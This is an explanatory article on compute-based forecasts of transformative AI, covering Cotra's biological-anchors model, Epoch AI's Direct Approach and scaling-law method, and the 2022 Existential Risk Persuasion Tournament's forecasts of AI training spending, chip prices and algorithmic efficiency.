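# Forecasts of the computing power needed for transformative AI, and how experts and superforecasters differ

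## What is being forecast, and who are the forecasters?

Compute-based forecasting estimates when transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, might arrive. A forecaster first estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then the year in which a company or government could pay for that much. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, which estimates the requirement by comparison with brains, genomes and evolution. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model* (2023), from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimates it from scaling laws, the statistical regularities that link a model's size and training data to its error.

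Both models also need forecasts of chip prices, budgets and algorithms. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and experts made predictions about all of these. Rose Hadshar points out in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a write-up produced with FRI, that FRI did not ask them how much compute TAI would need. The tournament is therefore evidence about how the groups differ on the compute people will be able to buy, but not on the compute TAI would need.

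### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Totals are so large that forecasters write them with exponents, so 1e23 FLOP means 10 to the power of 23 operations. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, so the total compute it performs also depends on how long it runs.

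For language models there is a simple rule of thumb. A model holds a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, and reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so 2 FLOP. The backward pass, in which the training program works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) derives the usual factor of 6 this way:

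training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*UberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to a list of openly available models. A Llama model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes out at 7.2e23 FLOP. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those only the active ones count.)

That is a small model by current standards, yet it took several times the compute of GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts GPT-3 at about 1e23 FLOP. GPT-4 took around 1e25. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) covers a longer span, from about 1e17 FLOP for the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to an estimated 3e26 for the largest runs of 2026, an increase of more than nine orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

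### The compute TAI would need and the compute someone can afford

How much compute TAI would need is a question about technology. How much a developer can afford is a question about money and chips:

affordable training compute = spending on the training run × FLOP per dollar

Epoch AI calculates FLOP per dollar by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of seconds in its working life, then dividing by its price. At $5,000 per chip, this gives about 4e17 FLOP per dollar for 2023.

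Both bigger budgets and more compute per dollar have contributed to the growth of training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports Epoch's cost estimates of $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. Compute rose about a hundredfold between the two and cost rose about twentyfold, so a dollar bought roughly five times as much compute. That gain is faster than the long-run trend of about 1.3-fold a year in computing performance per dollar, which *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) also takes from Epoch. However, two runs with heavily rounded figures are weak evidence for a rate. On either figure, bigger budgets account for most of the increase in compute.

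Algorithmic progress enters on the other side. Better methods reach the same performance with less compute, so the requirement falls from year to year. Cotra's model has it falling by half every few years. Epoch AI instead leaves the requirement fixed at its 2023 level and multiplies the affordable amount by the gain since then, which gives what it calls effective FLOP. The two ways of keeping the books are equivalent, and in both of them TAI comes within reach in the first year when

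spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain > requirement

Suppose, as an invented example, that TAI would need 1e30 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, the richest developer spends $100 million on a run, and a dollar buys 1e18 FLOP. The developer can afford 1e26 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of what TAI needs. Ten years later, the budget is $10 billion, a dollar buys 1e19 FLOP, and better algorithms do the same work with a tenth of the compute. The developer can now buy 1e29 FLOP, equivalent to 1e30 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, which is just enough. With a budget of only $1 billion, the run would be too small by a factor of ten. If TAI needed 1e33 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, even the $10 billion run would be too small by a factor of a thousand.

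So a mistake about the requirement can easily matter much more than a disagreement about budgets. Hadshar similarly notes that in Cotra's model, if the requirement is low enough, TAI could arrive very soon even if spending grows as slowly as the superforecasters expect.

Budgets and algorithms cannot improve for ever, and Epoch AI bends both curves towards a ceiling with the function

κ(v, l) = l × (1 − e^(−v/l))

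where v is the value the trend alone would give and l is the limit. While v is far below l, the function returns almost exactly v. When v equals l it returns 63% of l, and after that it flattens out just under the limit. For spending, the limit is a share of gross world product, which Epoch AI puts between 0.0137% and 1.46% (an 80% interval). At the world output of 2023 that means anything from about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion for one training run. Since every term is uncertain, Epoch AI runs the whole calculation many times with values drawn at random from its distributions. The share of runs in which the inequality holds by a given year is the model's probability of TAI by that year.

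Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, quotes Cotra's caveat that she would treat her model's output as a rough estimate of TAI dates only for the period 10 to 50 years ahead. Cotra expected the model to overstate the chance of TAI in the very short term, when a lack of datasets, robustness testing or regulatory compliance could hold up a project that had enough compute. She expected it to understate the chance for the 2070s, because researchers would probably have found some entirely different path by then.

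### Probabilities over orders of magnitude

Nobody knows the requirement to within a factor of ten. Cotra's median estimates for neural networks alone run from about 1e31 to about 1e38 FLOP, depending mostly on how long the system must act before it can learn from the result. A single number would hide this uncertainty, so forecasters give a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of their belief over the possible values.

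The discussion under *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, an Epoch essay, includes one person's forecast of the computing power needed for transformative AI. The forecast centres on about 1e32 FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If the exponent follows a bell curve, the median is 1e32 FLOP, and there is a 5% chance that the requirement is below about 1e27 and a 5% chance that it is above about 1e37. The largest runs of 2026, at an estimated 3e26 FLOP, fall just below that range, without adjusting for better algorithms since 2023.

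A distribution like this only makes sense on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten. On an ordinary number line, 1e27 and 1e32 would both be indistinguishable from zero next to 1e37. An ordinary average is also misleading, because the larger figure determines almost all of it. If 1e28 and 1e36 FLOP are equally likely, their average is 5e35, while the midpoint of their exponents gives 1e32.

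Logarithms are also practical because they turn the affordability formula into a sum. In the invented example, 10 for the budget plus 19 for FLOP per dollar plus 1 for algorithms makes 30. A quantity with steady percentage growth gains the same number of OOM every year, so a gap in OOM can be converted into years. If effective compute grows by half an OOM a year, closing a gap of five OOM takes ten years, and a forecaster who is wrong about the requirement by a factor of 100 (two OOM) is wrong about the date by four years.

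The base year matters when comparing two such distributions. Cotra stated hers for 2020 algorithms, and a requirement of 1e32 FLOP stated for 2020 algorithms is easier to meet than one of 1e32 FLOP stated for 2023 algorithms.

### What counts as transformative

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is older than Cotra's model. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes a 2016 version by Karnofsky and objects that it is far from obvious what a change on that scale would consist of. Cotra kept the comparison on purpose. In an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described TAI as a program or set of programs with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, which leaves open what form the software takes. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she defined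 TAI more concretely as AI capable of speeding up economic growth tenfold, because growth rose from roughly 0.1% to 1% a year across the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI uses a projected growth rate of 1.9% a year for the world economy, so a tenfold increase would mean 19% a year.

FRI used different definitions in the survey it sent to XPT participants after the tournament, with separate ones for TAI and artificial general intelligence (AGI).

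| Term | Where | What has to happen | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI | Cotra | Software changes the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | A judgement about impact |
| TAI | Epoch AI | AI exists that would bring such a change if people deployed it widely | A judgement about potential |
| AGI | XPT exit survey | Cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour, or AI brings an equally profound transformation | Labour markets, or a judgement about impact |
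| TAI | XPT exit survey | World GDP in some year exceeds 115% of its highest earlier level | GDP statistics |

The last row differs from the others. Under Epoch's definition, a system counts as soon as it exists, even if regulators keep it off the market for a decade. Under the survey's definition, it would not count until the growth appeared in the statistics. The survey's wording does not mention AI as the cause of the growth, but its reference to the earlier peak does exclude recoveries. An economy that falls from 100 to 80 and climbs back to 96 has grown by 20%, but it would not count because it is still below its old high.

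The respondents did not treat AGI and TAI as synonyms. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and TAI, on the GDP definition, 3.8%. Many superforecasters must have thought AI could replace human labour without world output jumping by 15% in a year. The median expert gave 25% and 16%. These answers are noisy. Asked in the same survey about growth above 15% by 2100, the superforecasters gave 3% and the experts 10%. Both figures are lower than those they gave for the same event by 2070, which is incoherent. The superforecasters' gap between AGI and TAI is much too large for this noise to explain, but it is harder to be sure about the experts' gap.

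In the tournament itself, FRI asked when a single system would pass four tests of "advanced AI", including a two-hour adversarial Turing test and an old Atari game. The superforecasters' median was 2060, so they thought this was far easier to reach than AGI. Surveys of machine-learning researchers have asked about human-level machine intelligence, which one widely used version defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Cotra regards that as a stronger condition than TAI, since machines that only complement human workers could also be transformative. A forecast date for one of these milestones is at best indirect evidence about another.

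### The forecasters

A superforecaster is someone with a record of high accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. That record comes from short-run questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics, and implies no special knowledge of AI. Eighty of the XPT's 169 participants were superforecasters.

The other 89 were experts, whom FRI's analysis sorts into three kinds:

- Domain experts work on the subject of the question, here AI.
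- General existential-risk experts study risks to humanity as a whole.
- Non-domain experts work on another risk, such as biosecurity, nuclear weapons or climate change.

The sorting depends on the question. A virologist is a domain expert on pandemics and a non-domain expert on the price of chips.

Published "expert" figures often merge all three kinds of expert, because so few AI specialists answered. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar counts 14 to 19 experts per question on spending and algorithms, but only 5 to 7 were AI domain experts. About a third came from fields other than AI or general existential risk, so the expert forecasts in these results don't represent the views of AI researchers specifically.

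Merging groups of experts can change a figure a good deal. One XPT question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The median was 1% among superforecasters, 3% among all experts and 9% among AI domain experts. But there were only five domain experts, so their median is one person's answer. Reporting the groups separately avoids mixing them, but can produce figures that depend on very few people. Other publications use even looser labels. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes all 169 participants as "domain experts and superforecasters", and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms "specialists" and "generalists".

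It is not obvious whether experts or superforecasters deserve more trust on questions about compute. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts about a related problem, how to quantify the risks of AI. Participants rated human domain experts as the most valid source of estimates, but a scarce one. They thought some superforecasters could compete with specialists on certain tasks, but doubted that this would hold for highly technical questions about AI.

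Cotra's and Epoch's own numbers come from outside these groups. Cotra's are one analyst's judgements, and Epoch's combine historical trends with polls of its own staff. Comparing them with an XPT median means comparing one person or a small team with the median of many forecasters.

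## How much training compute have experts thought transformative AI would need?

The best-known estimate, Cotra's, covers an enormous range. For the algorithms of 2020, her distribution has a median of roughly 3e35 FLOP, about twelve OOM more than GPT-3 used. She gives about a 10% chance that 3e28 FLOP would be enough, and another 10% chance that TAI would need more than any of her biological comparisons suggest. The median and the 3e28 figure are approximate because Cotra charts the combined distribution without listing its percentiles, so they have to be reconstructed from the medians and weights of its parts.

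Cotra released the work as a draft in 2020. She wrote in the post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the particular estimates were "very much in flux" and that she cared more about feedback on the structure.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra's central estimate is that the human brain does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP per second. She assumes a transformative model would use about ten times as much, 1e16 FLOP per second, given how sophisticated AI architectures seemed in 2020.

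That is the compute needed to run the model. Training compute also depends on how much data the model needs, which in turn depends on its number of parameters. In typical neural networks, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP every time the network produces an output. A model working at human speed would produce between one output every ten seconds and ten outputs per second. (People speak about 2.5 words a second and take about a quarter of a second to react.) These ranges allow anything from 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. Cotra centres her estimate on 3e14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

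She then calculates

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, where a subjective second is the amount of thinking a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model must act before the training program can evaluate its performance. The rest of the formula is the number of data points that a model with P parameters needs. Cotra put α at about 0.8, based mostly on scaling results from 2020.

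A commenter on Cotra's post *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives the report's median data requirement as 22 trillion data points. With a horizon of 32 seconds, training takes 1e16 × 32 × 2.2e13, or about 7e30 FLOP, which is close to Cotra's own median of 1e31 for short horizons.

Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty. She considers everything from one second to several years plausible, a range of about eight orders of magnitude from H alone. A next-word prediction can be checked immediately, whereas a model learning to run a research project might have to work for months before anyone could judge its approach.

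Cotra's case for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any language-based job. Cotra thought a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as people do, and she doubted that researchers could write such an efficient training algorithm by hand. They might instead have to train a model on the task of learning itself (meta-learning), where each data point is a whole episode of learning a new skill. Natural selection presumably shaped human learning in a similar way, with each result taking about a generation. This suggests a horizon of months or years.

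As a rough check, she estimates the compute needed to train a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person. Assuming a one-hour horizon and a model somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, she gets 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. That cost would explain why nobody had trained such a model, but this is weak support because many other theories would explain it too.

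Several things could also make the horizon much shorter. People can reward good intermediate steps, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. A model could learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into a long decision. Skills learned on short problems may carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's Dota-playing system became very strong with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about twenty minutes.

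A model would most likely need to learn skills with both short and long horizons, and the compute required depends heavily on the mix. Suppose 80% of the training data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, 80% of the remainder to ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. Cotra calculates that the average horizon would then be 15 minutes. If the share at each step is 20% instead, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

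She ends up dividing the range into three bands, each three OOM wide, and treating each as a separate hypothesis:

- Short horizons run from one second to 17 minutes, with a median requirement of 1e31 FLOP.
- Medium horizons run from 17 minutes to about 12 days, with a median requirement of 3e34 FLOP.
- Long horizons run from about 12 days to 32 years, with a median requirement of 1e38 FLOP. (Cotra's text gives 8.8 hours as the lower end, but this must be a slip, because it fits neither the width of the band nor its median of about a year.)

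### The genome, a lifetime and evolution

The genome hypothesis keeps the long horizon and the assumption that running the model takes about as much compute as the brain, but it replaces the 3e14 parameters with 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome. Its rationale is that evolution searched through small genomes that coded for large brains, and researchers might do something similar. The median requirement is 3e33 FLOP.

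Cotra doubts that anyone could quickly design such a compact architecture. She finds it more plausible that genome size gives some indication of how much long-horizon learning is needed. But mice have about as much DNA as humans. If genome size determined the cost, a model that learned video games as quickly as people do would have cost a little over $2 million in 2020. She considers the lack of such a model substantial evidence against the hypothesis.

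The lifetime hypothesis starts from what a brain computes between birth and about age 32. That is a billion seconds at 1e15 FLOP per second, or 1e24 FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft player. Cotra raises this by three orders of magnitude, to 1e27 FLOP, because machines learn much less efficiently than humans. For example, AlphaStar had the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes of experience. She also cites a brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts, in which the technologies tended to be three to five orders of magnitude worse on manufacturing cost.

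For the evolution hypothesis, she estimates the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. She assumes that 1e21 ancestors were alive at any time, and that the average one was something like a nematode worm, doing 1e4 FLOP per second. Over 1e16 seconds, that comes to 1e41 FLOP.

Cotra spent the least time on this estimate, and Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) later devoted a separate report to criticisms of it. Some obvious corrections would lower the figure, because researchers could use smaller populations than nature did and give clearer signals of success than survival does. Others would raise it, such as counting the precursors of neurons or the computation needed to simulate the DNA of very simple animals. Cotra leaves the number unchanged and admits that this is a fudge.

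### Combining the hypotheses

Before combining the hypotheses, Cotra lowers the probability of the smallest compute requirements. She argues that if a training run the size of AlphaStar's (1e23 FLOP) could produce TAI, some company would already have done it, or would at least be making a great deal of money from something close to it. She therefore sets the probability below 1e23 FLOP to zero and reduces it between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, with smaller reductions at higher levels. The lifetime hypothesis loses about 30% of its probability, and its median rises to 1e28 FLOP. The short-horizon hypothesis loses about 10%, and the others lose less than 5%.

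She then gives each hypothesis a weight:

| Hypothesis | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | 90% |
| More than all of these | none given | 10% | 100% |

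Cotra acknowledges that the weights are judgement calls. She gives medium horizons the most weight because she thinks clever training could plausibly shorten a horizon of months by two or three orders of magnitude, but less plausibly by five or six.

The last row is her estimate of the chance that even as much compute as evolution used would not be enough. She argues that this chance should be small because AI already does so well with so little compute. By her count, AlphaStar's whole training run used less compute than one second of evolution, which would lead us to expect the abilities of a tiny jellyfish. She could accept 25% for this row, but does not see how anyone would defend 50%.

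Similarly, Cotra puts 80% on the long-horizon hypothesis or one needing less compute, but could see someone else putting about a third there. Someone who took the sceptical figure in both cases would have a third of their probability at or below the long-horizon hypothesis, and three quarters at or below the evolution hypothesis. Their median would fall within the evolution hypothesis, whose own median is more than five orders of magnitude above Cotra's overall median.

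The percentiles also depend on the shape of each hypothesis's probability distribution. Bell curves on a logarithmic scale of compute, with a standard deviation of 4.5 orders of magnitude, come close to matching how much probability Cotra reports losing when she removes the low-compute end. They are therefore a reasonable approximation of her actual curves, although some of those are skewed and the genome curve is narrower. The table below uses these approximations, first with her weights and then with ten percentage points moved from long horizons to short ones.

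| Percentile | Cotra's weights | Ten points moved from long to short |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 3e28 | 1e28 |
| 25th | 3e31 | 7e30 |
| 50th | 3e35 | 4e34 |
| 75th | 1e40 | 2e39 |

The shift lowers the median by a factor of about seven. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, it would reach the new median less than two years sooner. The chance that 1e30 FLOP would be enough rises only from about 17% to 20%. So a modest disagreement about horizons doesn't change the forecast much, but switching from Cotra's weights to a real sceptic's does.

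Cotra's distribution has no 90th percentile, because she doesn't assign the last 10% of the probability to any particular amount of compute. She draws an arbitrary curve for that 10% on her chart, but only as a visual aid. When she converts the distribution into dates, she assumes that TAI will not arrive this century in those cases.

In this reconstruction, differences between the six hypotheses' medians account for somewhat over a third of the variance, and uncertainty within each hypothesis accounts for the rest. Someone certain that the medium-horizon hypothesis was right would still have an 80% range of about eleven orders of magnitude, mostly because nobody knows how large a model TAI needs or how the amount of training data required grows with model size.

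### What Cotra changed in 2022

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date for TAI from 2050 to 2040. Several of the reasons she gave in the *Two-year update* concern how much training compute TAI would need.

The main one is that she came to think a model with a narrower range of skills would be enough. In 2020, she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. By 2022, she thought it would probably be enough to automate most of the work of machine-learning research and engineering, because AI progress would then speed up manyfold and lead to models that could do the other work. A model that only has to work in one field can be smaller. Programming also gives quick feedback, which favours short horizons.

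She no longer thought the first transformative models would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people, which made the main argument for long horizons much weaker. She also added an explicit hypothesis for a scaled-up successor to GPT-3, an idea she had considered in 2020 but found less salient.

She had seen little evidence that the kind of learning she worried about in 2020 now took less compute to train, but she had changed her mind about whether TAI required it. A good part of the fall in her estimate therefore came from assuming that a less capable system would be enough. Two people who use the same definition of TAI can still disagree about how much compute it needs because they picture different ways of meeting that definition.

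By contrast, DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla results raised the requirement. They indicated that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so α should be 1 rather than 0.8. A model a thousand times larger would then need a thousand times the data, rather than about 250 times. Because the model's size is fixed by comparison with the brain, the extra data increases the compute needed for training.

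Some readers found it absurd that Chinchilla could put TAI further away, since it was a better recipe for training and anyone could still use the old one. The effect depends on what the forecast holds fixed. If TAI needs a certain level of performance, a better recipe reaches it with less compute. If TAI needs a fully trained model of a certain size, the finding means it needs more data, and so more compute, than people had thought. Cotra's method fixes the size, and the objection seems to me a fair criticism of that choice.

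### Deriving a requirement from scaling laws

Epoch's Direct Approach fixes performance instead. It starts from a scaling law of the Chinchilla type:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token of human text. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because human writing is not fully predictable. The other two terms are the excess, and they shrink as the model and its data grow. If compute is divided efficiently between parameters and data, DeepMind's estimates of the exponents imply that ten times the compute cuts the excess by about 30%.

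The harder step is deciding how small the excess must be for TAI. To do this, Epoch imagines a judge who reads a text and tries to tell whether a person or the model wrote it. The excess loss equals the average evidence an ideal judge gains from each token. If the excess is 0.01, the judge's odds of being right grow by about 1% per token and reach 100 to 1 after about 460 tokens. If the excess is 0.001, reaching those odds takes about 4,600 tokens.

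A forecaster can pick a length of text over which the model must pass for a human expert, such as a scientific paper, and work backwards to the excess loss the model can have and then to the compute it needs. Real judges are worse than ideal ones at telling the model from the expert, which lowers the compute required. The result is best read as an upper bound, since a model could presumably do transformative work without being able to imitate a scientist perfectly for thirty pages.

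This method does not rely on estimates of the brain, but it has a problem much like Cotra's horizon problem. With the exponents above, text ten times longer requires about 6.5 OOM more compute, so a forecaster who is unsure whether TAI must pass for human over a page or a book will also end up with a very wide distribution. The method further assumes that the scaling law holds many OOM beyond the largest run used to fit it.

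Hadshar notes that the model's default settings do not represent the overall views of Epoch's staff, so its output is not a poll of experts either.

### Other estimates

The forecast centred on 1e32 FLOP, from the discussion under Epoch's compute essay, is narrower than Cotra's and three and a half orders of magnitude (OOM) lower. Part of the gap exists because its base year is 2023 and hers is 2020. Three years of algorithmic progress account for about 0.3 to 0.5 OOM at the rates Cotra assumed, or 1.2 OOM at the historical rate Epoch uses for computer vision. At either rate, most of the gap is real disagreement.

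In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo instead asks what researchers could build with the methods of 2020 and a trillion times more compute. A trillion times GPT-3's training compute is about 1e35 FLOP, which is close to the median of Cotra's distribution. Readers who think that much compute would very probably produce TAI should therefore put most of their probability below her median. This question is easier to have intuitions about than a bare exponent, although it's not clear that those intuitions are worth much.

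Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how fast AI might take off also uses a training requirement as an input, then adds the feedback from AI systems that speed up research.

In the discussion under *Draft report on AI timelines*, a reviewer called Cotra's draft the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines but still thought the distribution should sit "substantially to the left". These views are compatible because someone can accept the method, replace every weight, and get a very different date.

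### Objections to the method

*AI timelines by bio anchors* (Aldred, 2022) collects the summaries, responses and rebuttals that had accumulated in less than two years. Much of the debate is about whether biology is relevant at all.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the approach outright in an exchange that Scott Alexander reviewed in *Biological Anchors* (2022). He argued that brains and computer programs use resources so differently that we can learn almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other uses. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of the critique addresses assumptions about how TAI will be developed that the report explicitly does not make. He added that Yudkowsky had misread the connection between the compute estimates and overall timelines.

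In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific weaknesses that sceptics raise and defends using the anchors more modestly, to show roughly where the requirement could lie. This seems reasonable for the lower weights and the evolution figure, but it makes the anchors much less informative, because a range from 1e28 to 1e41 FLOP is compatible with almost any date this century.

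The main criticism from David Roodman, an economist who reviewed a draft in April 2020, was more technical. He objected to the report's "ecumenical" approach, which gives every hypothesis some weight (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, 2022). The same discussion raises the Bayesian alternative of averaging the centres of two bell curves that describe the same quantity, with more weight on the more precise one.

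Dividing the weight between the hypotheses gives a much wider spread than the Bayesian combination. For example, the short-horizon and long-horizon hypotheses have medians of 1e31 and 1e38, each with a standard deviation of 4.5 orders of magnitude. If both are trusted equally, the two methods put the centre at about 3e34, but dividing the weight gives a standard deviation of 5.7 orders of magnitude, while the Bayesian combination gives 3.2.

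Cotra's way of combining her hypotheses is probably better for this purpose than the Bayesian formula, which suits independent measurements of one thing, like two thermometers in the same room. Her hypotheses are rival accounts of how TAI gets trained, and all except the evolution hypothesis use the same estimate of the brain's computing power, so an error in that estimate would affect all of those. Treating the hypotheses as independent would make the forecast look far more certain than it is.

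Chinchilla also prompted a commenter under the *Two-year update* to object to the brain comparison itself. An animal can't easily get more data, because it would have to live longer or take in information faster. Brains may therefore have evolved to be too large for the amount of data they learn from, and a smaller artificial network trained on much more data could match a person. Another commenter replies that this changes little, because a small model trained for longer uses about as much total compute as a large one trained for less. He compares GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP with roughly 1e23 for a 30-year-old brain. If he is right, total compute is a better anchor than model size, and the lifetime hypothesis deserves more weight than the 5% Cotra gave it.

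Data may also run out before compute does. The same discussion cites an estimate that 3.2 trillion tokens of text are publicly available for training language models, while the report's median requirement is 22 trillion data points. The reviewer of the draft argues that Cotra's framework can handle this, because a forecaster who believes data is the bottleneck can shift the distribution of compute requirements far upward, then lower it each year at the rate that data collection improves. This works arithmetically, but the distribution then no longer describes how much compute TAI needs, and forecasts of chip prices and budgets become much less useful for predicting when TAI will arrive. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes the framework as treating compute as a key bottleneck, and the framework's usefulness depends on that being roughly true.

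The framework was still being debated in 2026, although few defended its original date. Astral Codex Ten reviewed it that February and concluded that its assumptions had mostly held up better than those of its challengers, but that a timeline centred on the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. A rebuttal to this partial defence appeared the same month.

### Who has been asked

These distributions come from single authors, a small team and individual commenters. Cotra talked with many people for hers, but she did not collect numbers from them, and she says the conclusions are her own. Her report grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then technical advisors to Open Philanthropy, and several researchers told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the training compute. When she released the draft, the research organisation Ought had connected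 the model to its forecasting platform, Elicit, so readers could see other people's forecasts for various parameters. Unlike the XPT's participants, the people who chose to enter forecasts there were not a panel.

FRI could have asked XPT participants for a probability distribution over the compute needed for transformative AI, but it did not. Hadshar calls this the most notable gap in the comparison with Cotra's model, and the comparison with Epoch's model has the same gap. In both, FRI keeps the model's original compute requirement and changes only inputs for which it has forecasts. The participants' comments suggest that they would not have accepted either model's assumptions.

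We can't tell from the superforecasters' dates for TAI how much compute they think it needs, because their survey answers fit several explanations. In the exit survey, the median superforecaster gave TAI by 2070 a 3.8% chance, about a tenth of what Cotra's model gives with superforecaster inputs. A much higher compute requirement would explain the gap, but so would a belief that regulation or slow adoption will hold back growth, or a general distrust of models like this one.

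## What did the 2022 tournament's groups predict about chip prices, spending and efficiency?

The median superforecaster in the XPT expected the largest AI experiment to use $35 million of compute by the end of 2024, and roughly $300 million by 2050. Superforecasters also expected the price of computing to halve about every four years, and the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard to halve every 1.6 years. Experts predicted somewhat more spending and somewhat faster gains in efficiency. Hadshar uses these forecasts to replace Cotra's values for three terms of the affordability formula, although none of FRI's questions matched Cotra's inputs exactly.

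### How the tournament worked

FRI took its 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) through four stages of forecasting and discussion between June and 31 October 2022. Participants argued in writing within teams, and each team then wrote a rationale for its forecasts that summarised its members' arguments. For questions about a quantity, such as a price, every forecaster gave a 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentile. A 5th-percentile answer of $10 million means the forecaster sees a 5% chance that the true figure will be lower.

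The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the near future accurately also make better long-run forecasts. An ordinary tournament rewards accuracy once the outcomes are known, which is of little use for events in 2050 or 2100. Shortly before the XPT, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that such tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

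FRI therefore tested other rewards. According to its announcement of the results, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, these included bonus payments for participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. FRI hopes these two skills will prove to be early signs of a reliable long-range forecaster.

The compute questions fit the design well because most of them ask about the same quantity in 2024, 2030 and 2050, so FRI can eventually check whether the people who were closest in 2024 were also closest later. Nobody yet knows how well a superforecaster's record predicts their accuracy on the 2050 questions because, as Hadshar points out, no one has evaluated superforecasters over such a long period.

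About 40% of the superforecasters (31 or 32 people) and less than a quarter of the experts (14 to 21) answered each of these questions. Only five or six of those experts specialised in AI, and AI specialists don't necessarily know much about chip manufacturing, so the expert figures below combine all three kinds of expert.

### Spending on the largest AI experiment

In question 46, FRI asked how much developers would spend on compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The table shows the superforecasters' forecasts. Its outer columns give the medians of the group's 5th- and 95th-percentile answers, and the last row follows from the two above it.

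| Superforecasters | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending by the end of 2024 | $10 million | $35 million | $70 million |
| Doubling time, 2024–2050 | 11.2 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 years |
| Implied spending by the end of 2050 | $50 million | $300 million | $1 billion |

FRI inferred the doubling times from the answers for the first and last years:

doubling time = years between the two dates × log 2 / log(later value / earlier value)

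Reversing this calculation recovers the 2050 figures. For example, a doubling time of 8.4 years allows 3.1 doublings in 26 years, which turns $35 million into about $300 million. All three results are round numbers, which people tend to give as forecasts, so they are probably very close to the group's actual answers. Hadshar's comparison with Epoch's model gives growth rates of 6.4% to 11% a year, which lead to nearly the same lowest and highest figures.

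A single doubling time doesn't show when the growth happens. On a steady path from $35 million to $300 million, spending would reach $57 million by 2030. But FRI's summary of the teams' arguments counts 2030 forecasts below $110 million as "lower", so typical forecasts were probably above $57 million. If the superforecasters' 2030 median was about $100 million, they expected spending to double every four years until 2030 and then about every thirteen years. One team predicted that spending would level off after 2030 and perhaps fall.

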